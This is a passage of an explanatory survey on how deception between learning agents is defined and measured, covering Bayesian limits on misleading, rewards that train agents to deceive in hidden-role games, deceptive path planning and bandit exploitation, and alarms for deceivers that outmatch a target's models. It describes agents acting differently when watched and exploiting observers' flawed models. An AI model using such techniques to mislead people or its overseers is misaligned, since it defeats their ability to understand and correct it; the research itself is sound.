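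In *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove the general result, which an earlier paper by the statistician I. J. Good attributes to Alan Turing. In their example, Alice assigns probability 0.10 to a die being loaded to land on five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. If the die is loaded, a single throw has an 80% chance of showing another number and lowering her belief to 0.0964, but her belief after the throw is 0.10064 on average, slightly above where she started. The result also holds for L1 distance from the truth, which depends only on the probability of the actual state.

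They also show that there is a limit to how wrong an accurate Bayesian observer can be. By their formula, the chance that a red player lowers blue's belief that it is red from 0.30 to below 0.01 is at most ln 0.30 / ln 0.01, or 26%. The real limit is much lower. When the stranger is red, the ratio of blue's old belief to its new one averages at most 1, so at most one red player in thirty can cause a thirtyfold drop.

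All this assumes that blue updates by Bayes' rule and knows how red players behave. Suppose red has learned to chop 80% of the time, while blue still assumes 20%. Blue's average distance from the truth now rises by 0.8 × 1.13 − 0.2 × 0.74, or 0.76 nats per action. Red would not even have to copy green fully, since any chopping rate above about 40% makes blue worse informed on average. If q is red's real policy and π is now blue's mistaken model of it, the average change is

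KL(q ‖ π) − KL(q ‖ m)

Red misleads blue on average if blue's idea of red players predicts red's conduct less well than its idea of strangers in general.

Blue can also be right about how often red chops but wrong about when. If blue watches one-fifth of the time, and red chops 80% of the time when watched and 5% of the time otherwise, red's overall rate is the 20% that blue assumes. But blue only sees what red does while watched, so it is misled by the same 0.76 nats per action. To avoid this, blue would have to know that red's behaviour depends on being watched.

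On this measure, a deceiver can therefore systematically mislead a target only if the target has a wrong model of the deceiver's policy or of the context in which the deceiver acts, or doesn't reason by Bayes' rule. An experimenter should average over all the deceiver's actions, including those that exposed it. If we counted only the times red chopped a tree, red would seem to deceive even a blue player who knew its policy perfectly.

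The limit also means that the average score can fall to zero while the deceiver behaves the same way. This happens once blue learns that red players chop as often as green ones. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether a predator's imitation of its prey's mating signal is still deceptive after the prey have adjusted to it. A similar question arises in the signalling game in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018), where the target knows the deceiver's strategy. In the game's "deceivable region", the deceiver sends the same message for every state in an interval, so the target learns only that the state lies in that interval. I'd call that target uninformed rather than misled.

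In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Sobel (2019) does allow that a fully rational target can be deceived. He defines a message as deceptive if another available message would have led to beliefs closer to the truth, so he judges each occasion separately. A red player who chops deceives blue on that occasion, because an attack would have left blue better informed. Sobel agrees that a rational target is not deceived "on average", and adds that the target may still prefer a game with some deception to one where nobody learns anything.

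### False alarms and missed deceptions

An honest mistake can increase the target's distance from the truth as much as a deception can. If Steffi mistakenly told Paul that there was no philosophy talk on Friday, and his confidence that there was none rose from 0.50 to 0.90, his distance from the truth grew by 1.61 nats, which is more than blue's did. But the gap between Steffi's belief and Paul's shrank, from 0.49 nats to 0.02 if she was 95% sure there was no talk.

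So the better score here is the increase in the gap between the deceiver's and target's beliefs, KL(d ‖ b′) − KL(d ‖ b), which is positive for the red player and negative for Steffi. It requires a second belief model for the deceiver, and it still doesn't distinguish a skilled red player from an untrained one that chops at random. Some philosophers would also deny that deliberately moving someone towards a false belief is always deception. Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, introduces a category of manipulation that causes false beliefs without being deceptive.

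A gap in beliefs at a single moment is even less informative when agents have seen different things. Suppose one blue soldier has seen the stranger attack and gives red a probability of 0.63, while another has seen it chop a tree and gives red 0.10. The gap between their beliefs is 0.85 nats, or 1.07 in L1, although neither has misled the other. Kaman's cooperating agents used such a gap as a reason to exchange messages.

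*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (Berga, 2026) proposes a deception score with a safeguard against this. An agent adds up the absolute differences between its own beliefs and its estimate of another agent's beliefs, but the total counts only if the agent has noticed a problem in the communication, such as contradictory messages or actions that don't match stated intentions. The two soldiers would normally score zero. However, missing or garbled messages also count as problems, so a faulty radio could make an innocent disagreement look like deception. The red player would score zero for chopping its tree, because it has sent no message and contradicted nothing.

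A before-and-after comparison misses deception that maintains a false belief. *AVCORP* (2026), a paper on helping language-model agents resist deception, includes this case in its definition. Suppose blue has seen the red player chop a tree and now gives red a probability of 0.10. Red wants to attack but waits until blue has walked away. If blue infers nothing from not seeing an attack, its belief stays at 0.10, so the size of the change and the increase in distance from the truth are both zero. If blue had seen the attack, its belief in red would have risen back to 0.30. Compared with that outcome, waiting kept blue 1.13 nats further from the truth.

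Deception by omission is harder to measure because the score depends entirely on what the silence is compared with. If a red player keeps quiet and blue's belief stays at 0.30, red scores zero compared with no contact, but 1.20 nats compared with a full and credible confession. By the second standard, a green player who keeps quiet also scores 0.36 nats, so everybody in a hidden-role game would count as deceiving everybody else just by playing.

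Sobel nevertheless prefers to compare a message with other messages the deceiver could have sent, rather than with the target's prior belief. If every possible message would leave the target's beliefs worse than its prior, the prior standard would make deception unavoidable. That standard also does not count a seller as deceptive for revealing only part of the truth, if the buyer ends up somewhat better informed. Sobel would call this deceptive if the seller could have revealed everything, and he notes that leaving information out may also be deceptive under US Federal Trade Commission policy.

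A misleading truth can produce a negative score. Suppose Mary's truthful reply about Valentino's illness raises John's belief that he is ill from 0.05 to 0.95, and lowers his belief that she has seen him this week from 0.50 to 0.20. John's distance from the truth falls by 2.94 nats on the first question and rises by 0.92 on the second. Overall, his beliefs move 2.03 nats closer to the truth, so Mary appears unusually honest.

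The same thing could happen whenever a deceiver says only things that are true. *Deceptive Communication*, a study of evasions, cites Bill Clinton's statement that "there is no improper relationship" with Monica Lewinsky, which avoided a direct lie because the relationship had ended. *Lying with Truths* (2026) models a larger version, in which an agent receives only correct evidence but infers causal links that do not exist. If we scored that agent only on individual facts, it would appear better informed after every message, so we would have to score its causal beliefs too to detect the deception.

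### Which false beliefs do harm?

John's belief about Valentino's health might not matter to him. One way to decide which errors should count is to consider how the target will act on its beliefs. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) takes this approach. It defines false beliefs about the deceiver's type over a set of rounds, then measures the effect of the deceiver's policy by connecting those beliefs to the victim's behaviour.

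Sobel distinguishes deception from harm and works out how they are related. He calls a message damaging if another available message would have led the target to an action with a better result in the actual state. A worse belief doesn't always cause damage. Suppose blue shoots a stranger only if it thinks the stranger is more likely red than green. Blue holds its fire at 0.30, its belief with no contact, and at 0.10, its belief after the tree is chopped, so the chopping does blue no harm compared with no contact. An open attack would have raised blue's belief to 0.63, so compared with attacking, chopping the tree may have saved red's life.

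In later slides, *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) pairs each of several definitions of "more deceptive" with a group of decision-makers. Under each definition, one belief is more deceptive than another exactly when it is more damaging for the paired group, meaning that, in the actual state, nobody in the group does better with it and at least one member does worse.

| When belief B is more deceptive than belief A | Group for which B is more damaging |
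|---|---|
| A lies on a straight line between B and the truth | All decision-makers |
| Compared with A, B makes the truth relatively less likely, and never relatively likelier against any other state | Those with one right action for each state |
| B gives the truth a lower probability than A | Those who divide a stake among the states and gain the logarithm of what they put on the actual one |
| B makes the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question more likely | Those who only accept or reject a proposal |

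The third row is the KL distance to the truth, so by Sobel's result, a researcher who uses this distance assumes that the target's payoff works like that of this unusual gambler. With two states, as in the red-and-green game, the definitions agree because there is only one direction away from the truth, but they can differ when there are three.

In the Paris example, the escort driver has three possible destinations, A, B and C. The real one is A, and an observer starts by giving each a probability of one third. A vague route changes these probabilities to 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, while a decoy route towards B changes them to 0.20, 0.80 and 0. Both routes increase the distance between the observer's belief and the truth from 1.10 to 1.61 nats. The vague route also meets the strictest definition, in the first row, because it moves the belief directly away from the truth. Since the real destination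 is A, the vague route can't improve any observer's outcome, whatever he has to decide.

The decoy route does not meet that definition. It has convinced the observer of something false, but it has also let him correctly rule out C. If his only task is to decide whether to send someone to C, he is better off than before. But an observer who has to be waiting at the right door will go to B, and would probably call this route the more deceptive of the two. A researcher who wants to score implanted falsehoods separately from lost information must therefore measure which false beliefs gained probability, as well as how much the true belief lost.

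### Exploiting a learner that has no beliefs

All these scores need a target that assigns probabilities to something, and some learning agents assign none. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) studies two players who each try to lower their own cost, knowing only its latest value. A player needs no model of its opponent to do this. In every round, it nudges its action in a random direction, observes the cost, and then moves its action in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to that cost. Over many rounds this works like walking downhill, because nudges that raise the cost lead to larger moves back than nudges that lower it.

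The deceiver in this game receives a noisy hint about the victim's current nudge and adds a scaled copy of the hint to its own action. Whenever the victim nudges its action one way, the deceiver now tends to move in step with it. The deceiver's move changes the victim's cost too, and the victim's learning rule credits that change to its own nudge. On average, the victim's estimate of its own slope becomes

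true slope + c × Γᵀ × (effect of the deceiver's action on the victim's cost)

plus a small error that would be there anyway. Γ measures how closely the hint follows the nudge, and c is how strongly the deceiver uses it. Making the nudges smaller does not remove the extra term, so the players settle at a different equilibrium. The deceiver sends no message and never tampers with the costs the victim observes.

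In the paper's example, two players choose how much of two shared resources to demand, and the deceiver picks up a hint in 75% of rounds. The victim settles on demands of 0.48 and 1.44, instead of the 0.67 and 2.00 it would settle on without deception. The deceiver takes somewhat more of both resources, and its cost falls by about 1.15. The victim's cost, calculated from the paper's formula, rises by about 0.77.

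We cannot compute a KL divergence for this victim because it has no probabilities to compare. However, at any point its learning rule overestimates the extra cost of demanding more by about 0.6 times its current demand, and an experimenter who knows the cost function can measure that error directly. Whether the error amounts to a false belief is debatable. Those who define deception by false beliefs may prefer to call this case exploitation, although Tang and colleagues call it deception throughout.

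The victim makes the kind of mistake that systematic misleading requires. Its learning rule is sound if the other player explores independently, but here the other player doesn't, so the victim is wrong about the context in which its opponent acts. Tang and colleagues also tested three defences: delaying the hint by a round, secretly reversing the nudge at random after the hint had leaked, and drawing a new nudge. Each brought the players back close to the original equilibrium. The difference between the defended and undefended runs measures what the deceiver achieved. As before, this is a comparison with an alternative, but here it is applied to the victim's behaviour.

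## What happens when agents are rewarded for misleading others?

Experimenters can also use a deception score as a reward, giving an agent a bonus during training based on how far its actions move a target's belief from the truth. They can then check whether the target ends up more mistaken and whether the agent wins more often. Aitchison and colleagues did this in Rescue the General. Earlier researchers had designed agents to consider an observer's beliefs when choosing actions, mostly so that the agents could hide where they were going.

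### Hiding a destination

In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina considered a convoy taking a VIP to one of five places while an enemy watches, ready to send an assassin once the destination is clear. They modelled the enemy as an observer who assigns a probability to each destination, which is higher the more progress the convoy has made towards it. These probabilities depend only on the convoy's current position, not the route it took, so a planner can calculate what the observer would believe at each position before the convoy sets off.

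Masters and Sardina call a step deceptive if some other destination is at least as probable as the real one. This covers hiding the truth as well as showing something false. The planner tries to keep the observer deceived until the agent is as close as possible to its goal, but it can't do so all the way. Let a be the shortest distance from the start to the real destination, b the distance from the start to a decoy, and c the distance between the two. The decoy stops working once the agent is within

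(a + c − b) / 2

of the real destination. If all three distances are 10, the agent gives itself away when it has 5 left to go. If the decoy is only 2 from the real destination, the agent can get within 1.

Masters and Sardina tested this on 50 problems using maps from video games. The shortest paths averaged 215.9 in length, and only 12% of them were still deceptive just before the limit. Walking to the decoy first kept every path deceptive up to the limit, but raised the average length to 375.2. A planner that searched only among deceptive positions did equally well with an average length of 248.7, about 15% longer than the shortest path. However, the automated observer in these tests does not account for deception or learn from what it sees. Masters and Sardina point out that a person would rule out the decoy as soon as the agent walked past it, but their observer does not.

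Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, do without a model of the observer. An agent called Alice knows which of two goals pays, and another, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains alone, and her objective is

expected reward + β × I(action; goal | state)

where the second part is the mutual information between her action and her goal. A positive β encourages her to reveal the goal, while a negative one encourages her to hide it. This information is the average KL divergence between how Alice acts for the actual goal and how she acts across all goals. If we replace goals with roles in the tree-chopping game, the divergence is 0.37 nats for red and 0.08 for green, which averages 0.16 because strangers are more often green. An agent can bring this to zero only by acting the same way whatever its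 role.

In a small grid with goals in the two top corners, an Alice who learned to hide her goal walked straight up for as long as she could before turning. Strouse and colleagues then fixed her policy and trained Bob to use what he saw of her. He took about 30% longer to reach the goal than when Alice had learned to reveal it. In a second game, Alice could hide her goal by taking a longer route to a master key that opened both doors, and she learned to do so in about half of cases. Bob nearly always beat or tied with an Alice who took the shortest route, but he did so well under half the time against one who hid her goal.

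Bob learned from Alice's actual behaviour, so he had the chance to discover her habits. His slowness is therefore better evidence of missing information than of a false belief.

In Liu and colleagues' work, the observer's belief is about the agent's reward function, that is, which of several goals the agent is really pursuing. For each possible goal, the model adds up how much expected reward the agent's actions have lost, measured against that goal. It gives goals with higher totals a lower probability. The paper's ambiguity method, described earlier, keeps these probabilities as even as possible. Its other method rewards the agent for actions that make little sense for any of the goals.

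The researchers scored each path by subtracting the observer model's probability for the real goal from its probability for the most likely false goal. An honest agent averaged −0.24 and the ambiguous one −0.16. Two versions of the irrational agent averaged −0.13 and −0.009, although the more irrational one sometimes took a path over four times as long as the honest agent's. All these averages are negative, so the methods made the model less certain of the real goal, but on average it still gave that goal a higher probability than any false one.

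The ambiguity method also needs accurate estimates of what each action is worth. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that it failed when agents had to learn these estimates by trial and error. Each estimate came from an agent trained to reach one goal without deception, and such an agent rarely visits the places on a deceptive path. Lewis and Miller's method chooses ambiguous actions during training as well, so the agent gains experience of those places. Its paths were 1.1 times as long as the shortest ones, compared with 1.6 times for the older method trained in the same way.

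Lewis and Miller then added a pirate, which tries to catch the agent by heading for the goal it thinks the agent is most likely to have. The pirate caught an honest agent in 64.5% of trials and an agent using the new method in 54.0%. An agent that used the older method and had to learn by trial and error did worse than the honest agent and was caught in 79.5% of trials.

The new method's advantage was smaller than the researchers had expected, because the agent sometimes moved the pirate's belief away from the truth but ended up worse off. Sometimes a detour lowered the pirate's belief in the real goal without changing which goal it thought most likely, so the pirate kept to its course while the agent lost time. At other times, the pirate fell for a decoy that was on its way to the real goal.

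### The bonus in Rescue the General

Aitchison and colleagues call their bonus Bayesian belief manipulation, or BBM. It rewards an agent for actions that, by its own estimate, will lower another player's belief in its true role. After each action, the agent computes the ratio

ρ = P(action | true role) / Σ P(action | role) × P(role)

where the sum runs over all the roles the agent might have. P(role) is the agent's estimate of what the observer currently believes about it. The numerator is the probability of the action for a player with the agent's true role, and the denominator is the probability the observer would have given it without knowing the role. The bonus is −log ρ, so an action earns something if it is less typical of the agent's role than of a stranger in general.

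If a red player chops a tree, ρ is 0.20 / 0.62 = 0.32 and the bonus is 1.13 nats. If the player attacks, ρ is 0.80 / 0.38 = 2.11 and the bonus becomes a penalty of 0.74 nats.

Both figures match the changes in blue's KL distance from the truth calculated earlier, because ρ is the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies blue's belief in the true role. BBM therefore rewards exactly the increase in this distance if the agent's estimates are right and the observer follows Bayes' rule.

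The probabilities in ρ also depend on what the observer thinks the agent has seen. The nested estimate is the agent's guess at this. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose the red soldier is about to shoot at the general while a blue soldier watches, and blue gives it a 0.30 probability of being red. If blue knows that the soldier can see the general, blue might expect a red player to shoot 90% of the time and a green one 5% of the time. The shot then raises blue's belief sharply, and red loses 1.08 nats. If blue doesn't know about the general, it might think both roles are equally unlikely to shoot in that direction. Then ρ is 1 and red loses nothing. An agent that used only its own view would treat the two situations alike.

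### How the agents learn these estimates

A part of the agent called the deception module supplies the estimates. It learns to predict the other players' roles, with the true roles from the simulator as training targets. It also learns to predict what the other players' modules predict about the agent itself, with those modules' outputs as targets. For example, if blue's module predicts that the red soldier has not seen the general, red's module is trained to predict that blue thinks so, whether or not red has seen the general.

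Nobody has to label anything by hand, but the experimenter needs access to every agent's internals during training. That access is easy to get when one laboratory trains all the agents together. The method would not work against a human or another developer's agent, whose predictions are hidden. A module trained on one group of opponents could still estimate the beliefs of another group, but the estimates might be poor if the new opponents reason differently.

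The bonus depends on these guesses even when they are wrong. Suppose red thinks blue expects red players to chop 20% of the time, but blue has learned that they chop 80% of the time, as green players do. Red still gets a bonus of 1.13 nats for chopping a tree, even though blue's belief has not changed. The total bonus during training is thus weak evidence of deception, and a fair test has to use the target's own beliefs.

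### What the experiment found

Aitchison and colleagues did use the target's own beliefs. They compared two groups of four training runs. In one group, only red players received the bonus, with a weight of 0.5, so chopping a tree in the cut-down game would add about 0.57 to their reward. In the other group, no players received the bonus.

| Red players | Blue's average probability for the true roles | Red's score |
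|---|---|---|
| With the bonus | 0.617 ± 0.08 | −7.21 |
| Without the bonus | 0.707 ± 0.07 | −8.71 |

Both differences are in the direction the researchers hoped for. If every game ended in an outright win or loss, red's scores would correspond to winning about 14% of games with the bonus and 6% without it. Red was still likely to lose, but the bonus at least did not lead it to neglect the general.

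The evidence on blue's beliefs is weaker. The two intervals, 0.537 to 0.697 and 0.637 to 0.777, overlap, though that alone doesn't rule out a real difference. More runs would settle the question, but with only four on each side, the answer depends on how the researchers calculated the intervals. If they used the usual large-sample formula, the difference of 0.09 has a margin of about 0.11 and could easily be zero. If they corrected for having only four runs, the margin is about 0.08, which is just small enough to exclude zero.

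Both intervals also contain 0.659, the average blue could reach by knowing only how many players had each role. Taken at face value, then, the experiment can't show that blue was worse informed than a soldier who knew only those numbers. The bonus may have stopped blue from learning who had which role rather than giving it a false belief.

The 0.659 benchmark is hard to reproduce for the game's main line-up. A blue soldier faces three blue players, one green and one red. If it knew only these counts, it would give each player a 0.60 probability of being blue and 0.20 for each of the other roles, which averages to only 0.44 over the five true roles. A geometric mean over all six players, including oneself, does give 0.659 for a soldier that faces four players of one role and one of another, but that describes green's position rather than blue's. If the right benchmark for blue is well below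 0.659, blue learned a fair amount about the roles in both groups and learned less when red had the bonus. That would still suggest successful hiding more than successful lying.

An average over all the roles is also an imprecise way to detect what one red player has done. If it is a plain average over five other soldiers and only blue's belief about red changed, that belief would have to fall by 0.45 to lower the average by 0.09. Part of the fall probably came from beliefs about other players, because a red soldier who looks green makes the real green soldier look less green. Blue's probability that the red player is red would be easier to interpret.

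It would also help to test the trained red players against blue players from the other group. Red and blue learn together within each group, so comparing the groups doesn't separate red's skill at misleading from what blue has learned about red's habits. If red players with the bonus fooled only blue players who had not trained against such opponents, they would be exploiting an outdated model of red. As shown earlier, red cannot systematically mislead a Bayesian blue player who knows its policy.

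Starace and colleagues use BBM as a case study in their framework for classifying deception research. They rate its internal validity as high and its ecological validity as close to zero. The low ecological rating is fair for a game on a small grid where agents can't talk. The high internal rating seems generous, given eight training runs and such an uncertain difference in blue's beliefs.

### Deception without a bonus

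Aitchison and colleagues also found that, among players who received no bonus, green players learned to deceive but red players did not, even though hiding their role ought to help red players reach the general.

Red's failure may come from difficulty in learning rather than a lack of incentive. To benefit from a disguise, a red player has to act out of character for many steps, find the general, shoot him and win. An agent that starts by acting at random will rarely complete that sequence, so its training contains few examples of a disguise leading to a win. The bonus rewards each step as it happens, which would explain why it helped. Alternatively, disguise may help little in this game because red can win by finding the general quickly. The modest rise in red's score fits either explanation.

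Green's behaviour is more surprising, since green only needs trees and has no stake in the general. Being hard to identify might help green if it makes other soldiers less likely to shoot it. But green might also just happen to move like a player in another role, and gain nothing from the confusion. A belief measure would record the same fall in both cases, so it can't show whether green intended to mislead.

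The 2025 survey *AI Deception* distinguishes deception that is an explicit training objective from deception that emerges as an unintended by-product. Both occurred in Rescue the General. The red players, who had the clearest motive to deceive, learned to do so only when given an explicit bonus for it, while players with hardly any motive deceived without one. We therefore can't predict from a game's rules alone which agents will learn to deceive. These results come from one environment, so they don't show that agents with a motive like red's are generally safe without a bonus.

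### What the bonus encourages

Even with perfect estimates, BBM rewards behavior that may not help the agent. In the cut-down game, if blue's assumptions about red's habits stay fixed, red earns 1.13 nats for the first tree it chops, 1.31 for the second, and close to 1.39 for each later one, for as long as it keeps chopping. By then blue is practically certain that the stranger is green, and lowering its belief that the stranger is red from 0.001 to 0.0003 will hardly change what it does. If the bonus is weighted too heavily, red might prefer chopping trees to looking for the general. Red's higher score suggests that this did not happen at a weight of 0.5.

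Discounting later rewards also encourages red to mislead early and postpone its exposure, whether or not the delay is useful in the game. Suppose red chops a tree and later attacks, so that blue's belief falls from 0.30 to about 0.10 and then returns to 0.30. Without discounting, red gains 1.13 nats and then loses the same amount. If rewards lose 1% of their value per step and the attack comes 50 steps after the tree, red keeps about 0.45 nats, even though blue's belief ends where it started.

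This sum is correct only if red's estimate of blue's belief is updated to reflect each action. The bonus is calculated as if blue's belief will fall by the factor ρ, but the next estimate comes from the deception module, which may not reflect that fall. If the estimate stayed at 0.30, red would earn 1.13 nats for every tree it chopped, even though the predicted changes in belief never accumulated.

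### Shaping beliefs only when it pays

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, which uses BBM as a baseline, criticises it for calculating its bonus one step at a time and for always encouraging deception, whether or not this serves the agent's task. The first criticism needs some qualification, because reinforcement learning adds up future bonuses as well as the current one, so an agent with BBM can learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. The second criticism is serious, and the pirate experiment also shows that a belief can move far from the truth without benefiting the agent that moved it.

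The paper's alternative, D-BOS, has no reward for deceiving. It estimates what each observer believes about the agent's role and projects these beliefs several steps ahead with Bayes' rule. A second network, the critic, learns how much game reward the agent can expect when the observers hold a given set of beliefs. Training adjusts the policy to bring about beliefs for which the critic predicts high reward. If blue will hold its fire anyway, the critic should assign little value to making blue even surer that red is green. If the observer is a teammate who would help a player it recognised, the same method can teach the agent to reveal its role.

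BBM takes the agent's current action probabilities as given and rewards the agent for choosing a misleading action. D-BOS instead calculates how changing the policy would alter those probabilities, and so what an observer would infer. With D-BOS, Red could therefore learn to make an attack less revealing, as well as to attack less often.

The paper reports that D-BOS outperformed both BBM and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, in hidden-role games including Rescue the General and versions of Avalon. The largest gains came in mixed-motive settings, where an agent may need to hide from some players and be recognised by others. These results support the idea that belief changes should serve the task. They don't show whether BBM makes blue's beliefs less accurate than ordinary training does, because D-BOS could outperform both methods either way.

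The paper's version of Rescue the General also leaves out the most distinctive part of the original design, the estimate of what the observer thinks the agent can see. D-BOS instead uses the agent's own observation together with public information, so a red soldier could not notice that blue is unaware of the general. The paper uses a learned nested estimate only in Avalon, where the agent must track allies and enemies with different views.

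In *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, Mareddy and Maity (2025) trained a robber and a police officer on grids with real and fake targets. They shaped the rewards to encourage the robber to deceive and the officer to infer the robber's intentions. An observer with an incentive to see through deception is a harder test than the fixed observer in Masters and Sardina's route planner, because a trick that works early in training may stop working once the observer learns to expect it.

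## Can an agent tell that it is being deceived?

Most of the deception scores described so far require information the target lacks, such as the true state or the deceiver's belief. An experimenter can look these up in the simulator. The target has only its own rewards, the other agent's behaviour and any model it has of that agent. How much deception it can detect depends on the depth of that model.

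### Models inside models

Researchers often use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to describe a single agent that acts on its beliefs about a hidden state. In 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended this to the interactive POMDP, in which the hidden state also includes another agent's goals and beliefs. Those beliefs may be about the first agent, so the first agent's model of the other can contain a model of itself.

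An agent's depth of mentalising is how many of these layers it can handle. The main papers on this subject start counting at −1:

- A level −1 agent models nobody and treats other agents' actions as part of the environment.
- A level 0 agent assumes that the other agent is at level −1 and infers its goals from its actions.
- A level 1 agent assumes that the other is at level 0 and plans how its own actions will change that agent's beliefs.
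- A level 2 agent assumes that the other is at level 1, so it expects attempts at manipulation.

Each agent models only the level directly below its own, so a level 0 target facing a level 1 deceiver considers only level −1 agents as explanations for the deceiver's behavior. Bayes' rule can only move probability among these hypotheses, so more evidence doesn't help the target identify the deceiver. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the target instead becomes confident in whichever level −1 agent would have been most likely to behave that way.

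To add the deceiver to its list, the target would need to model an agent that itself models the target. The target would then be at level 2, and a level 3 deceiver could exploit it in the same way. An agent that could model every possible opponent would have to contain a complete model of itself, which leads to logical paradoxes. As shown earlier, a deceiver can systematically mislead a Bayesian target only if the target's model of it is wrong, and a difference in depth ensures that it is.

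### A buyer that hides its preferences

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated agents of different depths in a shopping game. A buyer enters a maze with an apple at the end of one arm and an orange at the end of the other. It walks to one of them and gains the value it places on that fruit, minus the distance walked. A seller, who knows the distances but not the buyer's preferences, watches and then sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then purchases one fruit, gaining its value minus the price, and the seller earns the price. The two fruits' values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

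A level −1 buyer treats the two choices separately, so it usually walks to the apple if the apple is worth more to it than the distance. If the buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, a level 0 seller infers that the apple is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges just under 8 for the next one.

A level 1 buyer can foresee these prices. Suppose it values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5, and the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away. The table shows a simplified calculation, which leaves out the randomness in how the paper's buyers choose.

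| Buyer walks to | Gain from the walk | Seller's price for an orange | Gain from buying an orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The orange | 0.5 | About 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The apple | −0.5 | About 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

Walking to the apple loses the buyer 1 at first but saves it about 4 on the orange. In the simulation, level 1 buyers took any apple within about two steps, however little they liked apples. They also misled the seller more subtly. When the apple was 7 steps away, a level −1 buyer began to favour it once it was worth 7, but a level 1 buyer did so only once it was worth about 7.5. This made the seller underestimate how much the buyer liked apples.

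A level 2 seller expects these tricks. If the buyer picks a very close apple, the seller ignores the choice and sets the same prices whatever the exact distance. For an apple a little further away, it charges more, but not in proportion to the distance. If the buyer walks to the more distant fruit, the seller treats this as strong evidence of a real preference, because a bluffing buyer would have taken the closer one. This leaves a level 3 buyer few options, so it mostly behaves like a level 1 buyer.

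Unlike the red players in Rescue the General, these buyers got no bonus for misleading the seller. Their bluff came from ordinary reward combined with a model of the seller. However, the researchers built that model in, and the buyers planned their moves rather than learning by trial and error, so the experiment doesn't show that a trained network would discover the same bluff.

### Measuring bluff and scepticism

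Alon and colleagues plot three information measures as curves but do not print the values. The simplified game gives a rough idea of how large they are.

The mutual information between the buyer's preferences and its first choice measures how much the buyer reveals. For a level −1 buyer, it is 0.69 nats when the fruits are equally far away and 0.33 nats when the apple is 1 step away. For a level 1 buyer that always takes the close apple, it is zero.

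The seller's trust is the KL divergence from its new belief to its old one. When the seller starts with no idea of the buyer's preferences, a level 0 seller's belief moves by 0.11 nats if the buyer takes an apple 1 step away, and by 1.61 nats if the apple is 8 steps away. A level 2 seller's belief doesn't move at all when the apple is 1 step away. A small change in belief can therefore mean that the target is defending itself against a deceiver that is still trying to mislead it.

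The last measure is the KL divergence from the buyer's real policy to the policy the seller assumes. It was large when a level 1 buyer faced a level 0 seller, and much smaller when a level 3 buyer faced a level 2 seller. This divergence resembles the first term in the earlier formula for how far a deceiver misleads a Bayesian target on average. That formula subtracts a second term, so a large divergence makes deception possible but doesn't prove it.

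### A definition for outmatched targets

*ℵ-IPOMDP*, a later framework from some of the same researchers, is designed for the shallower agent. The Hebrew letter aleph (ℵ) stands for opponents outside the target's set of models. The framework sets four conditions for deception:

- The deceiver expects to earn at least as much by deceiving as by any other policy.
- The target holds a false belief for some period.
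- The false belief leads the target to act in a way that is worse for it and better for the deceiver.
- The deceiver reasons more deeply than the target, so the target doesn't notice.

The target has a false belief whenever

P(wrong type | history) ≥ P(true type | history)

where an agent's type combines what it wants with what it believes. A shallow target can't represent a deeper deceiver's beliefs, so the test mainly compares probabilities for what the deceiver wants. At deeper levels it can also cover what the deceiver seems to think of the target. For example, an enemy might pretend both to be a friend and to regard the target as one.

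This test is easy to meet. In the tree-chopping game, blue gives "green" a probability of 0.70 before the red stranger acts, so blue has a false belief by this definition. The observer in Paris who gives each destination one third has one too, because ties count. The test doesn't distinguish error from ignorance or show who caused the false belief, so the other conditions have to do that.

The ideal measure of harm would compare the target's reward with what it would have earned if it had recognized the deception. The target can't calculate this, so the framework subtracts the target's expected reward from its actual reward. A shortfall is a useful warning, but bad luck or an over-optimistic model could also cause one.

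### How to pass for a random sender

The main test is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered, and if it refuses, neither gets anything.

A level 0 receiver thinks it faces one of three simple senders. One makes random offers. The other two bargain, starting near zero and offering more after each refusal, but one insists on keeping at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5. The receiver refuses a bargainer's low offers until they improve. It accepts any offer from a random sender, because refusing can't change the sender's next offer.

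A level 1 sender therefore pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a simple bargainer would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. For all 12 rounds, the receiver kept believing that the sender was random, while the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's minimum.

The disguise works because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. An offer of 0.1 has a probability of 1/11 whether it is the first or the eleventh in a row. A random sender would make eleven consecutive offers of 0.1 or less only about once in 140 million attempts, but Bayes' rule doesn't detect this. It only compares the hypotheses with each other, so one can be favored even if none of them explains the offers well.

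### An alarm for when no model fits

The ℵ-mechanism adds that missing question. In every round, the receiver runs two checks on each type of sender it knows about.

One check uses the pattern of offers. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from each type of sender and compresses them with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress well, so a long run of identical offers stands out from the offers a random sender would make. In games where behaviour doesn't depend on earlier rounds, the receiver can instead compare how often each action occurs with how often it should.

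The other check compares the receiver's total reward with its totals in simulated games. A receiver that accepts every offer from a random sender can expect about 6 units over 12 rounds, and roughly 80% of its totals will be between 4.6 and 7.4. If a sender offered 0.4 once and then 0.1 eleven times, the same receiver would get only 1.5.

Two settings, δ for the pattern and ω for the reward, control how strict the checks are. At 0.1, a result passes if it falls between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated results. At 0.3, it must fall between the 30th and 70th. The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check, and the alarm goes off when no types are left.

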